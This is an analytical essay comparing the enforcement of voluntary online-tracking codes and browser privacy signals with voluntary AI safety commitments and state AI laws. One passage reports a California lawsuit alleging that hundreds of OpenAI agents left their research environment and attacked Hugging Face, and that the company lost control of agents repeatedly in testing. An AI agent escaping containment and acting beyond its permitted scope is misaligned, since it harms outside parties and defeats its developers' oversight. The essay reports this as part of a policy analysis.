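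American financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. But they publish their opinions on listed companies, and a federally supervised board inspects their work, so someone is more likely to discover a fault they let pass. Accounting firms are already interested in the new work. In November, the assurance business of EY, one of the largest of these firms, published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which advises directors on overseeing AI. Such firms have reputations to protect and experience reporting to boards. They would still need people who can tell whether a model is hiding something, and most of those people work for AI companies or a few small research groups.

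A company could reduce the conflict of interest by letting someone other than its managers choose its reviewers. Anthropic already does this by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The accord leaves the reports with a committee of independent directors, who can ask awkward questions more easily than managers can but still owe their duties to the company.

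Audits would help outsiders more if companies published the results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, and they recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta establish them. If only the board sees the audit reports, next year's reviewers will be able to record that an auditor exists but not what it found. Even a two-page public summary would help if it stated which controls the auditor tested, what the company refused to show, and which faults remained. The summary would reveal little to an attacker if the company had time to make repairs before publication.

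## Penalties for breaking a voluntary code

Tests and audits that uncover broken promises change little if the company faces no penalty. If a company earns $10 million by breaking a promise and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the penalty must cost it more than $50 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. That penalty can be a fine, a published finding or a lost customer. The advertising codes had three kinds of enforcer: a company hired by the networks, a trade watchdog and a public agency.

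### TRUSTe and the missing complaints

The NAI principles of 2000 required members to work with an independent enforcement programme or, failing that, to undergo audits and publish the results. The NAI hired TRUSTe, whose privacy seals Edelman found on a disproportionate share of untrustworthy sites. TRUSTe took complaints from the public and summarised them in monthly "Watchdog" reports. Dixon collected every mention of the NAI in those reports up to September 2007. The last column totals the monthly figures.

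| Period | What TRUSTe published about the NAI | Disputes listed |
|---|---|---|
| March to December 2002 | Complaints received, some by type | 60 |
| January 2003 to December 2004 | Disputes resolved, by type | 141 |
| January 2005 to August 2006 | Disputes resolved, total only | 305 |
| September 2006 to September 2007 | Nothing specific to the NAI | none |

TRUSTe's public records clearly became less detailed. In March 2002 they showed 30 complaints, all about opt-out cookies, the fault that would dominate Dixon's own tests five years later. In November and December 2005, TRUSTe resolved 138 disputes, more than in the previous ten months together, but by then it no longer gave the type of complaint, so outsiders could not tell what had gone wrong. The rising totals don't prove that members were behaving worse, because complaints received and disputes resolved are different measures. The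 records also contain at least one error, since the entry for December 2003 lists two disputes but says 16 of them were about targeted advertising.

TRUSTe was also an associate member that year of the NAI, the group it was supposed to police. Dixon found no public evidence that it ever carried out the random audits that the principles called for. The FTC had suggested in 2000 that sanctions might include publishing violations or referring companies to the commission. The Watchdog reports did neither, and companies left the NAI and rejoined it without apparent consequence. The old membership lists mark one network, MatchLogic, as "suspended" in September 2001, but its parent company was going bankrupt that month, so the word may refer to the state of the business and not to a punishment.

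### The Better Business Bureau's decisions

The DAA's code had a better enforcer. The Better Business Bureau's national council ran an accountability programme that investigated companies and published its decisions. It published the first six in November 2011, less than three months after the Interactive Advertising Bureau's compliance deadline. All six concerned the duty to offer an easy opt-out. By the end of the decade the programme had published roughly a hundred decisions. Each told the public far more than TRUSTe ever did, naming the company, describing the fault and recording what the company had agreed to change.

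The programme could not fine anyone. If a company refused to cooperate, the programme could publish the refusal and refer the case to a government agency, usually the FTC. Referrals were rare because nearly every company agreed to change. This helped the people who then got a working opt-out, but it did little to deter violations. If the programme took two years to notice that a network was ignoring a rule, the network could fix the fault and keep the money it had made in that time. Complying from the start would have gained it nothing, except avoiding a decision that few of its customers would read.

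A hundred decisions in about eight years is also a small number. When the Carnegie Mellon team tested popular websites in the summer of 2011, half the pages where they expected a notice didn't have one.

### How Section 5 makes a promise enforceable

The FTC doesn't enforce industry codes themselves, but Section 5 lets it act against a company that deceives its customers, including one that says it follows a code and doesn't. The commission considers what a reasonable consumer would take the company's words to state or imply, and whether the claim was likely to affect that consumer's choices. A law-firm article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), adds that the commission judges the "net impression" of a statement, so careful wording in one sentence may not protect a company.

 

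In March 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Chitika, an advertising network that told people they had opted out of tracking without saying that the opt-out expired after ten days. Chitika then resumed tracking them. The settlement required it to offer an opt-out lasting at least five years and to destroy identifiable data collected while the opt-out was faulty. Chitika paid no fine because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, the FTC obtains an order, usually lasting twenty years, and can then seek a penalty for each breach.

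Google was already under such an order when Jonathan Mayer caught it tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser. Safari blocked third-party cookies by default but made an exception when a person submitted a form to the third party. Google's code submitted an invisible form on the person's behalf, so Safari accepted a cookie from Google's DoubleClick and then allowed more DoubleClick cookies. Meanwhile, a Google help page told Safari users that the browser's default setting had the same effect as opting out.

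In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated an FTC order, without admitting liability. It was the largest penalty the FTC had won for such a violation at the time. The commission also objected to Google's claim that it followed the NAI code, which required members to disclose how they collected data. The voluntary code thus became part of a federal case, although neither the NAI nor its enforcer had brought the case. The penalty was small for Google, which had revenue of about $50 billion that year and took in the amount of the penalty roughly every four hours.

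The FTC brought a case against TRUSTe itself in November 2014. TRUSTe had said on its website that it rechecked certified companies every year. According to the FTC, it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The case came seven years after Dixon questioned whether TRUSTe was doing its job for the NAI.

### Companies that promise little

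Chitika would have had a good defence if it had written "this opt-out lasts ten days" beside the button, because the statement would have been true, even though the opt-out would have been just as useless. Section 5 therefore gives companies a legal reason to weaken their promises. 24/7 Real Media, for example, faced less legal risk after it weakened its opt-out promise in 2011. NAI associates, and companies that left the NAI and removed the claim from their websites, had no promise to break.

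The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, even when a company has broken no promise. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. That was difficult with tracking, because it is hard to put a price on the harm someone suffers when an advertising network knows he shopped for golf bags. Injury would be much easier to prove if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers.

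### Could the FTC enforce the AI pledges?

The law-firm article, published four days after the White House announcement of July 2023, argued that the FTC could enforce the companies' commitments. Executives had affirmed them at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The article conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, but it identified promises definite enough to enforce, such as testing models for listed risks and publicly reporting their limitations. It also cited FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-transfer programmes.

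The FTC would have a straightforward case if a company said that outside experts had tested a model and none had. Its case would be weaker for a promise such as protecting model weights from theft, because it would have to show that the claim mattered to customers' decisions. A bank choosing an AI supplier might care about it, but most people who use a chatbot have never heard of model weights. The Seoul commitments would be harder still to enforce, because they are promises to governments, not customers, about frameworks that the companies write themselves.

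The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or the 2026 accord. It was already investigating OpenAI in July 2023 over other matters, but no case is known to have followed. Its recent record doesn't suggest that it is eager to bring such a case. In December 2025 the commission set aside its own order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI. To enforce the accord, the FTC would have to sue companies over a document that the president signed with them.

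Even a successful case would probably end in an order without a fine. Google's 2011 order runs until 2031, but it concerns privacy, so breaking a promise about testing models probably would not breach it.

### California sues OpenAI

States have consumer protection laws much like Section 5, and California has used its law. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of AI agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

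Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. The FTC made a similar argument against Google. The complaint also treats the unsafe testing as a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public. That claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so it could also work against a developer that had signed no voluntary code.

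No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Bonta's office says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with published blog posts and redacted messages.

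California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a company misled 100,000 customers with one statement, the maximum would be $2,500 if the court counted the statement as one violation and $250 million if it counted each customer.

### What SB 53 adds

The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025 for cases like this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, probably because the law focuses on catastrophes. It defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control over a model is reportable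 if it causes death or bodily injury, but the agents at Hugging Face injured nobody.

California's SB 53 does more to enforce developers' safety promises than to address incidents. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the broken promise misled any customers.

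The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, accused it again in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not include loss of control. The company said it was confident it had complied.

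This accusation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it doesn't depend on an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI's best defence would be that it had assigned the tiers privately and had promised only to assess, not to publish. If the accusation is right, the maximum penalty is $3 million counting each release as one violation, or $12 million counting each missing tier. Gallagher notes that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

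No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. That may change, since the California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. SB 53 could also still enter the OpenAI case through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws.

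### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. They must also publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The separate office that will oversee incident reports made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so New York may find it easier to collect reports than to check them.

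Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. According to CSIS, it requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, a requirement that legislators removed from both the California and New York bills before they became law.

| Law | Fines possible from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
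| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |

The EU's fines can be much larger. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost a developer more than the fine. These penalties are for breaches of the act itself. A signatory that breaks the code of practice has not automatically broken the law, but it loses its simplest way of proving that it complied. The Commission is not known to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model, but it has had the power to do so for only four months.

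### Anthropic's two documents

A law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, instead of making its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy its legal framework. That policy still included the commitment to pause at the time. Gallagher calls the new framework significantly thinner because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic would then face SB 53's penalties only for breaking the thinner document.

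Anthropic said in December 2025 that the new framework would serve for legal compliance, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond what the law required. It presented the framework as a development of practices it had followed for years. There is a reasonable case for keeping the two separate. A company that wants to try a strict rule, and may have to correct it six months later, will be more willing to write it down if a mistake doesn't break the law. If every voluntary promise became a legal duty, companies might stop making such promises.

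But the arrangement also means that the law enforces the less demanding text, which gives companies an incentive to put fewer promises in it. In a hypothetical case, one company writes 40 checkable promises into its legal framework and another writes eight. Each has a 5% chance of breaking any given promise in a year, so the first expects two breaches and the second 0.4. If the attorney general pursues one breach in four and wins $1 million each time, the first company's expected penalties are $500,000 a year and the second's are $100,000.

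The $400,000 saving is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, so fear of fines alone can't explain much. Lawsuits, demands for internal documents and headlines about breaking the law probably matter more. Companies also get no legal credit for making detailed promises, so one that keeps 39 of its 40 promises has broken the law, while one that makes only eight vague promises and keeps them all has not.

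OpenAI's legal framework included specific steps for every new model, so the Midas Project could count the missing tiers. This would be harder to do with Anthropic's framework. A separate legal document need not be less thorough in every respect, since OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control and its voluntary one does not.

Making the stricter policy Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53 would not have preserved its commitment to pause. The law penalizes a company for breaking its current framework, but lets the company change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the commitment in February 2026 just as it did, with the same explanation.

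Despite the split, Anthropic could still face the kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI if it told customers that it followed its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy when it didn't.

### Setting a minimum

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the basic design of SB 53. The law lets companies design their own practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and it gives the government evidence with which to check those practices and write better rules later. The report treats the law as a first step and lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Its defence works only if the frameworks contain enough to check. Gallagher argues that an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because Anthropic designed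 the framework to be easy to pass.

California's government has since moved towards the critics' position. It recommended in November 2026 that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature has already rejected milder versions of some of these proposals. CSIS notes that a shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

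## The same browser signal with a law behind it

California law requires many companies to honour Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal that differs from Do Not Track by only a few characters. This sets a legal minimum on a question that advertisers and privacy advocates could not settle between themselves. The W3C had worked on two earlier privacy standards without such a law behind them. Its work on Do Not Track ended without agreement on what the signal meant, and thousands of websites ignored P3P, the 2002 standard for machine-readable privacy policies, even though its meaning was precise.

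### Meaningless policies under P3P

A website using P3P could summarise its privacy policy in a string of short codes and send the string with a cookie. `TEL`, for example, meant that the site used the data for telemarketing. By default, Internet Explorer refused a third-party cookie that came with no codes, or with codes for practices that Microsoft had classed as unsatisfactory. An advertising network that wanted the browser to accept its cookies therefore had to send codes that Microsoft accepted.

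The policy a site sent didn't have to be true. Internet Explorer looked only for unsatisfactory combinations of codes and skipped any code it didn't recognise, so it accepted meaningless policies. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in 34% of the policies collected from 33,139 websites. Internet Explorer would have accepted the cookies in 98% of the faulty cases. In 2009 Facebook's whole policy was the word `HONK`, and Amazon's in 2010 was `AMZN`. Microsoft's own support website had recommended one faulty policy, which appeared 2,756 times, as a way around a problem in the browser.

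Some of the errors were probably typing mistakes. But the 34% includes only errors that software could detect, so it leaves out strings that were valid but false. Another 4,360 sites used a string that a technical blog had recommended because it would get a cookie past any privacy setting. The researchers checked 30 of these sites by hand. They could find no privacy policy at 15, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes.

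In January 2002, Lorrie Cranor, who led the group that wrote P3P, objected to a proposal to add a code to a policy (Cranor 2002). Internet Explorer would skip the code, which in effect meant "just kidding". She wrote that many people thought the FTC would regard this as deceptive. By 2010, however, the FTC had not acted against any company over a false machine-readable policy.

### How GPC works

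Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed GPC in 2020. According to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), they worked with publishers such as the New York Times, the browser makers Mozilla and Brave, and the EFF. When Joe turns GPC on, his browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to every request, where Do Not Track added `DNT: 1`. The browser also sets a value that programs on the page can read.

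The main difference is what a company must do after receiving the signal. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets people forbid companies to sell their personal information. A 2020 amendment extended this to "sharing", which means passing the information on for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses, even if no money changes hands. Under the state's regulation, the signal counts as a valid request to stop both. It applies to the browser and to any profile linked to it, including a pseudonymous one, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026). The California rule therefore protects Joe's file under 58213, which the NAI's strictest rules never protected because it didn't contain his name.

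According to *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026), the law covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make half their revenue from selling such data. A covered business may still pass data to a "service provider" if their contract bars the provider from using the data for its own purposes.

Suppose the sporting goods shop is a covered business. If Joe has GPC on, the shop can still keep its own record that he looked at golf bags, and it can hire an outside firm to count its visitors. It can't let USAad add the golf bags to a profile that USAad also uses when Joe visits the travel site.

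### Why the narrower meaning held

The W3C group spent years debating whether "tracking" included counting visitors, preventing fraud or keeping billing records. GPC avoids most of that argument because it concerns selling and sharing data and leaves a site free to collect it. The standard also didn't have to define "selling" or "sharing". W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2024) describes the signal as a person's assertion of "their applicable rights", so regulators and courts settle disagreements about those rights, and no company has a veto.

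The dispute over default settings also matters much less now. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) allows tools to turn the signal on by default, since their users may expect this. California's regulation requires only that the tool's maker make clear that the signal opts people out of the sale and sharing of their data.

Because its meaning is narrower, GPC does less than many advocates wanted from Do Not Track. USAad can still put a cookie on Joe's computer, and Google can still use what he searches for on its site. A narrow definition alone would not have saved Do Not Track. The DAA's promise of February 2012 was narrow, and it lapsed anyway because no law held the companies to it.

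Gilbert (2026) writes in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* that companies are still unsure how far the opt-out reaches. The number of states involved depends on how one counts. In November 2025, four states (California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey) legally required businesses to respect GPC. Gilbert counts 23 states with broad privacy laws and says that more than half require or at least recommend honouring signals of this kind.

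### The fines

California can fine a company the first time it ignores an opt-out, whereas the FTC could not fine Chitika for a first deception. The state brought its first major case over GPC in 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) summarises that case and several later ones.

| Year | Company | Penalty | What the state alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
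| 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Did not disclose sales of data through trackers or process GPC |
| 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Shared health-related browsing data after people opted out |
| 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Kept tracking people despite opt-out signals |
| 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Did not apply GPC to everything a known customer did |
| 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Did not process opt-out signals |

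Healthline's website also had a cookie banner that falsely claimed to turn tracking off. The Disney case went further than the earlier ones by addressing how widely a company must apply the signal. If a person is logged in, Disney must now apply the opt-out to every service linked to the account, and it must report to the attorney general every 60 days until it fully complies (Paul, Weiss, *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026*, 2026). Hertz agreed to test its opt-outs every quarter (Smalley, *California fines Hertz $1.5 million for breaking state data privacy law*, 2026).

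In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that might be ignoring GPC. California has also penalised companies that offered no proper opt-out. In October 2026 Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million because its app had none, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million the following month (Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*).

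### How many sites comply

Many American websites record a visitor's choice in a "privacy string", a short code that advertising companies can read. In the older version, `1YNN` means the site told the visitor about the right to opt out and the visitor hasn't opted out. If GPC is on, the string should change to `1YYN`. Researchers can therefore send an automated browser from a Californian address to thousands of sites and count how many strings change.

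Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, checked 11,708 sites three times. They examined four kinds of record, including privacy strings, on sites that appeared to sell or share data. Aziz and Wilson crawled 7,896 popular sites in late 2025 and tested the older privacy string and its replacement separately.

| Study | Date of crawl | Sites with a record to check | Recorded the opt-out |
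|---|---|---|---|
| Hausladen and colleagues | December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |
| Aziz and Wilson, older string | August 2025 | 1,310 | 47% |
| Aziz and Wilson, newer string | August 2025 | 1,092 | 47% |

More than half of the sites that researchers could check failed to record a legally binding request, and the older measures barely improved in nearly two years. Results for the newer string improved more. An earlier study found that only 15% of sites set it correctly in April 2024. Some of that gain may come from Aziz and Wilson's lenient test, which passed a site if any one section of the string showed the opt-out.

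The table leaves out most of the sites that the law may cover. Only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data in Hausladen and colleagues' crawl had any of the four records. If 45% of that third opted people out, the researchers could confirm compliance at only about 15% of apparent sellers. The others may have complied without leaving a record, or may not have complied.

The advertising company also has to receive the correct string. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of the advertisers in their data never received either string. Tracking pixels are invisible images that report a visit to another company, and between 29% and 38% of sites loaded at least as many of them after the researchers opted out as before. The researchers couldn't see the contracts, so some of those companies may have been service providers, which can lawfully receive the data.

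California law does not forbid setting a cookie, so webXray's finding that 55% of sites set advertising cookies despite the signal is also not a count of violations. The company also reported that Google ignored the signal 86% of the time (The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*). Google, Meta and Microsoft all took issue with the audit, and webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations (Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*). The university researchers have no such interest and still find failures at about half the sites they can check.

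The fines are too rare to deter many companies. In April 2024, 1,946 sites in Hausladen and colleagues' sample failed the test. The five penalties in the first table total $8.4 million, or about $4,300 for each of those sites. This figure is rough, because one company can own many sites and the fined companies may not have been in the sample. Companies that get caught also have to pay for lawyers and years of monitoring.

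### Do Not Track and GPC in the same test

Comparing GPC in the 2020s with Do Not Track in 2013 does not isolate the effect of the law, because the two differ in other ways. GPC is a narrower request. European and state laws have required websites to offer choices, so many now use consent software that can respond to the signal automatically. GPC has probably also cost advertisers less so far. In 2013 the newest version of Internet Explorer sent Do Not Track by default, whereas the browsers that send GPC by default, such as Brave and DuckDuckGo's, have far fewer users.

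Dawoud and colleagues removed some of these differences by testing both signals on the same 998 websites in mid-2025. California's law applied to 602 of the sites but not to the other 396, for example because they belonged to non-profits. Companies use targeting cookies for personalised advertising. The table shows the fall in targeting cookies set by other companies, compared with an ordinary visit.

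| Browser setting | Sites under the law | Exempt sites |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track on | 8% | 23% |
| Third-party cookies blocked | 1% | 20% |
| GPC on | 41% | 34% |
| Ad blocker | 87% | 93% |

GPC removed five times as many of these cookies as Do Not Track did on sites under the law, but its lead was much smaller on exempt sites. That would fit with the law making the difference, but the evidence is mixed. GPC cut the total number of targeting cookies, including those a site set itself, by 55% on sites under the law and 56% on exempt ones.

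The study also relied on a single crawl, and cookie counts can vary between visits. Blocking third-party cookies reduced all targeting cookies on the regulated sites by 28%, although only about 4% of them belonged to another company's domain. Something other than the setting may therefore have lowered all of these figures. GPC's lead over Do Not Track is better evidence than either signal's percentage alone.

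Exempt sites may respond to GPC because they use the same consent software as everyone else, or because they aren't sure whether the law covers them. About 43% of their privacy policies mentioned the California act.

Companies' own policies show a sharper contrast. Among those subject to the law, 29% said they honoured GPC and almost none said they didn't. Only 2% said they honoured Do Not Track, and 34% said they didn't. Some sites didn't do what they claimed. Of 110 sites that claimed to honour GPC and set targeting cookies both with and without it, 39% set just as many when it was on. That figure somewhat overstates the failure rate, because it leaves out any site that stopped setting them altogether.

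### Blocking trackers in the browser

Internet Explorer blocked cookies based on websites' own statements about themselves. Safari and Firefox have since adopted methods that don't depend on such statements. Apple began limiting trackers' cookies in Safari in 2017 and blocked all third-party cookies by default in 2020. Mozilla, which had postponed its own plan in 2013, began blocking known trackers' cookies by default in Firefox in 2019. In 2022 it also gave each website a separate cookie store, so if USAad sets the number 58213 while Joe is at the sporting goods shop, it can't read that number when he visits the travel site.

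None of this requires USAad's agreement, but USAad can look for a way around it. The shop can load a USAad program into its own page, and the browser treats a cookie written by that program as the shop's. Dawoud and colleagues found that other companies' programs wrote 40% of all cookies, while only 4% came from other companies' domains. This helps explain why blocking third-party cookies did almost nothing on the regulated sites in their test. USAad still has to connect the shop's number with the travel site's, which it can do by passing identifiers through links. Safari limits this workaround by deleting most program-written cookies after seven days.

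Ad blockers do much better because they stop the programs from loading. They removed more than twice as many third-party targeting cookies as GPC did, without relying on the law or on advertisers' cooperation. But users usually have to install them, and a browser maker may have reasons not to build in strong blocking. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced in 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies but had abandoned the plan by 2025.

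A browser also can't block data sharing that happens outside it. If Joe gives the shop his email address, the shop can send it to USAad from its own server, and nothing in Joe's browser will reveal this. A law can forbid that transfer, but enforcing the law requires someone to look inside the company.

### How a voluntary specification became a legal duty

GPC began as a voluntary proposal, and fewer than ten websites had adopted it by February 2021. But California had already written rules in 2020 that required businesses to honour a browser-wide opt-out, without specifying the technology. The engineers designed GPC to fit those rules, and the state accepted it. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy agency, proposed regulations that would recognise GPC by name and require businesses to honour opt-out signals before they load trackers used for selling or sharing data.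 The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

The signal should also reach many more people soon. From 1 January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal, according to Cookie Gate's *GPC Signal Handling*. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicts that the change will help people across the country. In 2013 the advertisers withdrew their best offer when they saw how many people might send Do Not Track. Websites can't withdraw from a statute, but each additional user makes compliance more expensive, so more websites may decide to risk a fine.

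For AI, this history suggests only that a voluntary text can become the technical basis of a legal duty. The six companies in the September 2026 accord are working out standards for their controls, and the accord leaves open whether lawmakers will codify them. Those standards could be useful to a legislature even if companies follow them poorly at first, as websites did with GPC. But a clear specification does not by itself create a legal duty to follow it. Browsers could send Do Not Track as easily as GPC, yet California's 2013 law required websites only to disclose how they responded to it.

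## How far the comparison holds

The history of online tracking is a useful guide to voluntary AI commitments only if the advertising codes failed and AI companies are in a similar position. But the NAI survived its worst years, and AI companies differ from advertising networks in ways that could make their promises stronger or weaker.

### The NAI after its recovery

The NAI grew from two full members in 2003 to more than 90 by 2013, and passed 100 in 2016. It revised its code in 2008, 2013, 2015 and 2020, and some of the changes closed gaps that Dixon had found. For example, the 2008 version covered Flash cookies. *NAI's 2020 Code of Conduct Expands Self-Regulation for Ad Tech Providers*, by Harris, Gray and Richards, explains that the 2020 version covered more products and technologies. That version also banned behavioural advertising to anyone under 16.

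Dixon, who had called the NAI a failure in 2007, reportedly told a conference that the NAI's 2013 code was "remarkable". The World Privacy Forum's written praise that year was for a different code, the Commerce Department's code for mobile apps. The forum's *July NTIA meeting statement* calls that code the first "drafted with meaningful consumer input", which implies that the forum did not think the NAI's had been.

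The NAI's annual report for 2025, its 25th year, lists 74 members and more than 70 completed privacy reviews. The NAI kept 92% of its members and gained four, so it must have started the cycle with about 76 and lost six. It says mergers caused most of the losses.

But the NAI paused enforcement of its code on 1 July 2023 and replaced it with the Self-Regulatory Framework in December 2024. The code had always required members to let people opt out of advertising based on their activity across sites. The framework requires an opt-out only where a law does, according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*. The NAI's president, Leigh Freund, told MediaPost that "we didn't want to be a 51st state law." The NAI still reviews members annually, and Freund described the reviews as "no less rigorous" in IAPP's *Inside NAI's new Self-Regulatory Framework*, but they now focus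 on whether members have procedures for complying with the law.

Self-regulation declined after 2001 as the threat of law faded. By the time of this change, however, nineteen states had passed broad privacy acts, and members had to meet requirements that sometimes conflicted with the code. Californians lose little, because their state's law is stricter than the code was. But according to MediaPost, the laws in Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana don't appear to cover advertising based on a number such as 58213 with no name attached. If Joe lives in Iowa, the NAI no longer requires USAad to offer him an opt-out. Laws in some states thus led the industry to drop a protection that had applied in every state.

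The DAA's code still applies nationwide, and the Better Business Bureau's programme still enforces it. In March 2026 BBB National Programs (2026) published case number 147, against the advertising company Audiomob, which added an opt-out link to its ads and rewrote its privacy policy. The programme had decided roughly a hundred cases by the end of the 2010s, so if cases are numbered consecutively, it has decided about eight a year since then.

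Besides Do Not Track, then, what collapsed was the NAI's opt-out duty, in the states whose laws don't replace it.

### Why AI promises may be sturdier

Few companies can build a frontier model, and a disaster at one could hurt them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that if one of five AI companies caused a disaster, each of the five would lose 20 from reduced trust and new restrictions. A safeguard that costs a company 1.5 cuts its chance of causing the disaster by three percentage points. The company saves an expected 0.6, less than the safeguard costs, so it won't buy it for its own benefit alone. But the five companies together save an expected 3, so the other four have a reason to press for it. Advertising networks had much less reason to police one another, because advertisers could move their money from a network caught cheating to its competitors.

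Business customers may also ask for evidence of safety, especially if their insurers do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists several start-ups and two large insurers, Chubb and Munich Re, that offer cover for AI risks. But the policies cover only small and medium accidents, and the paper estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion. Customers and insurers are therefore more likely to ask about wrong answers and faulty products than about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

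The government's interest in AI for national security could make companies more careful or less. Officials who depend on a company's models want them to be secure. But a government that depends on an industry may also rescue it after a disaster, and a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. The paper calls this problem "charity hazard" and points out that a rescue and a regulatory backlash are to some extent alternatives. The more the government needs AI companies, the less they have to fear the backlash that gives them a reason to police one another.

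### Why they may be weaker

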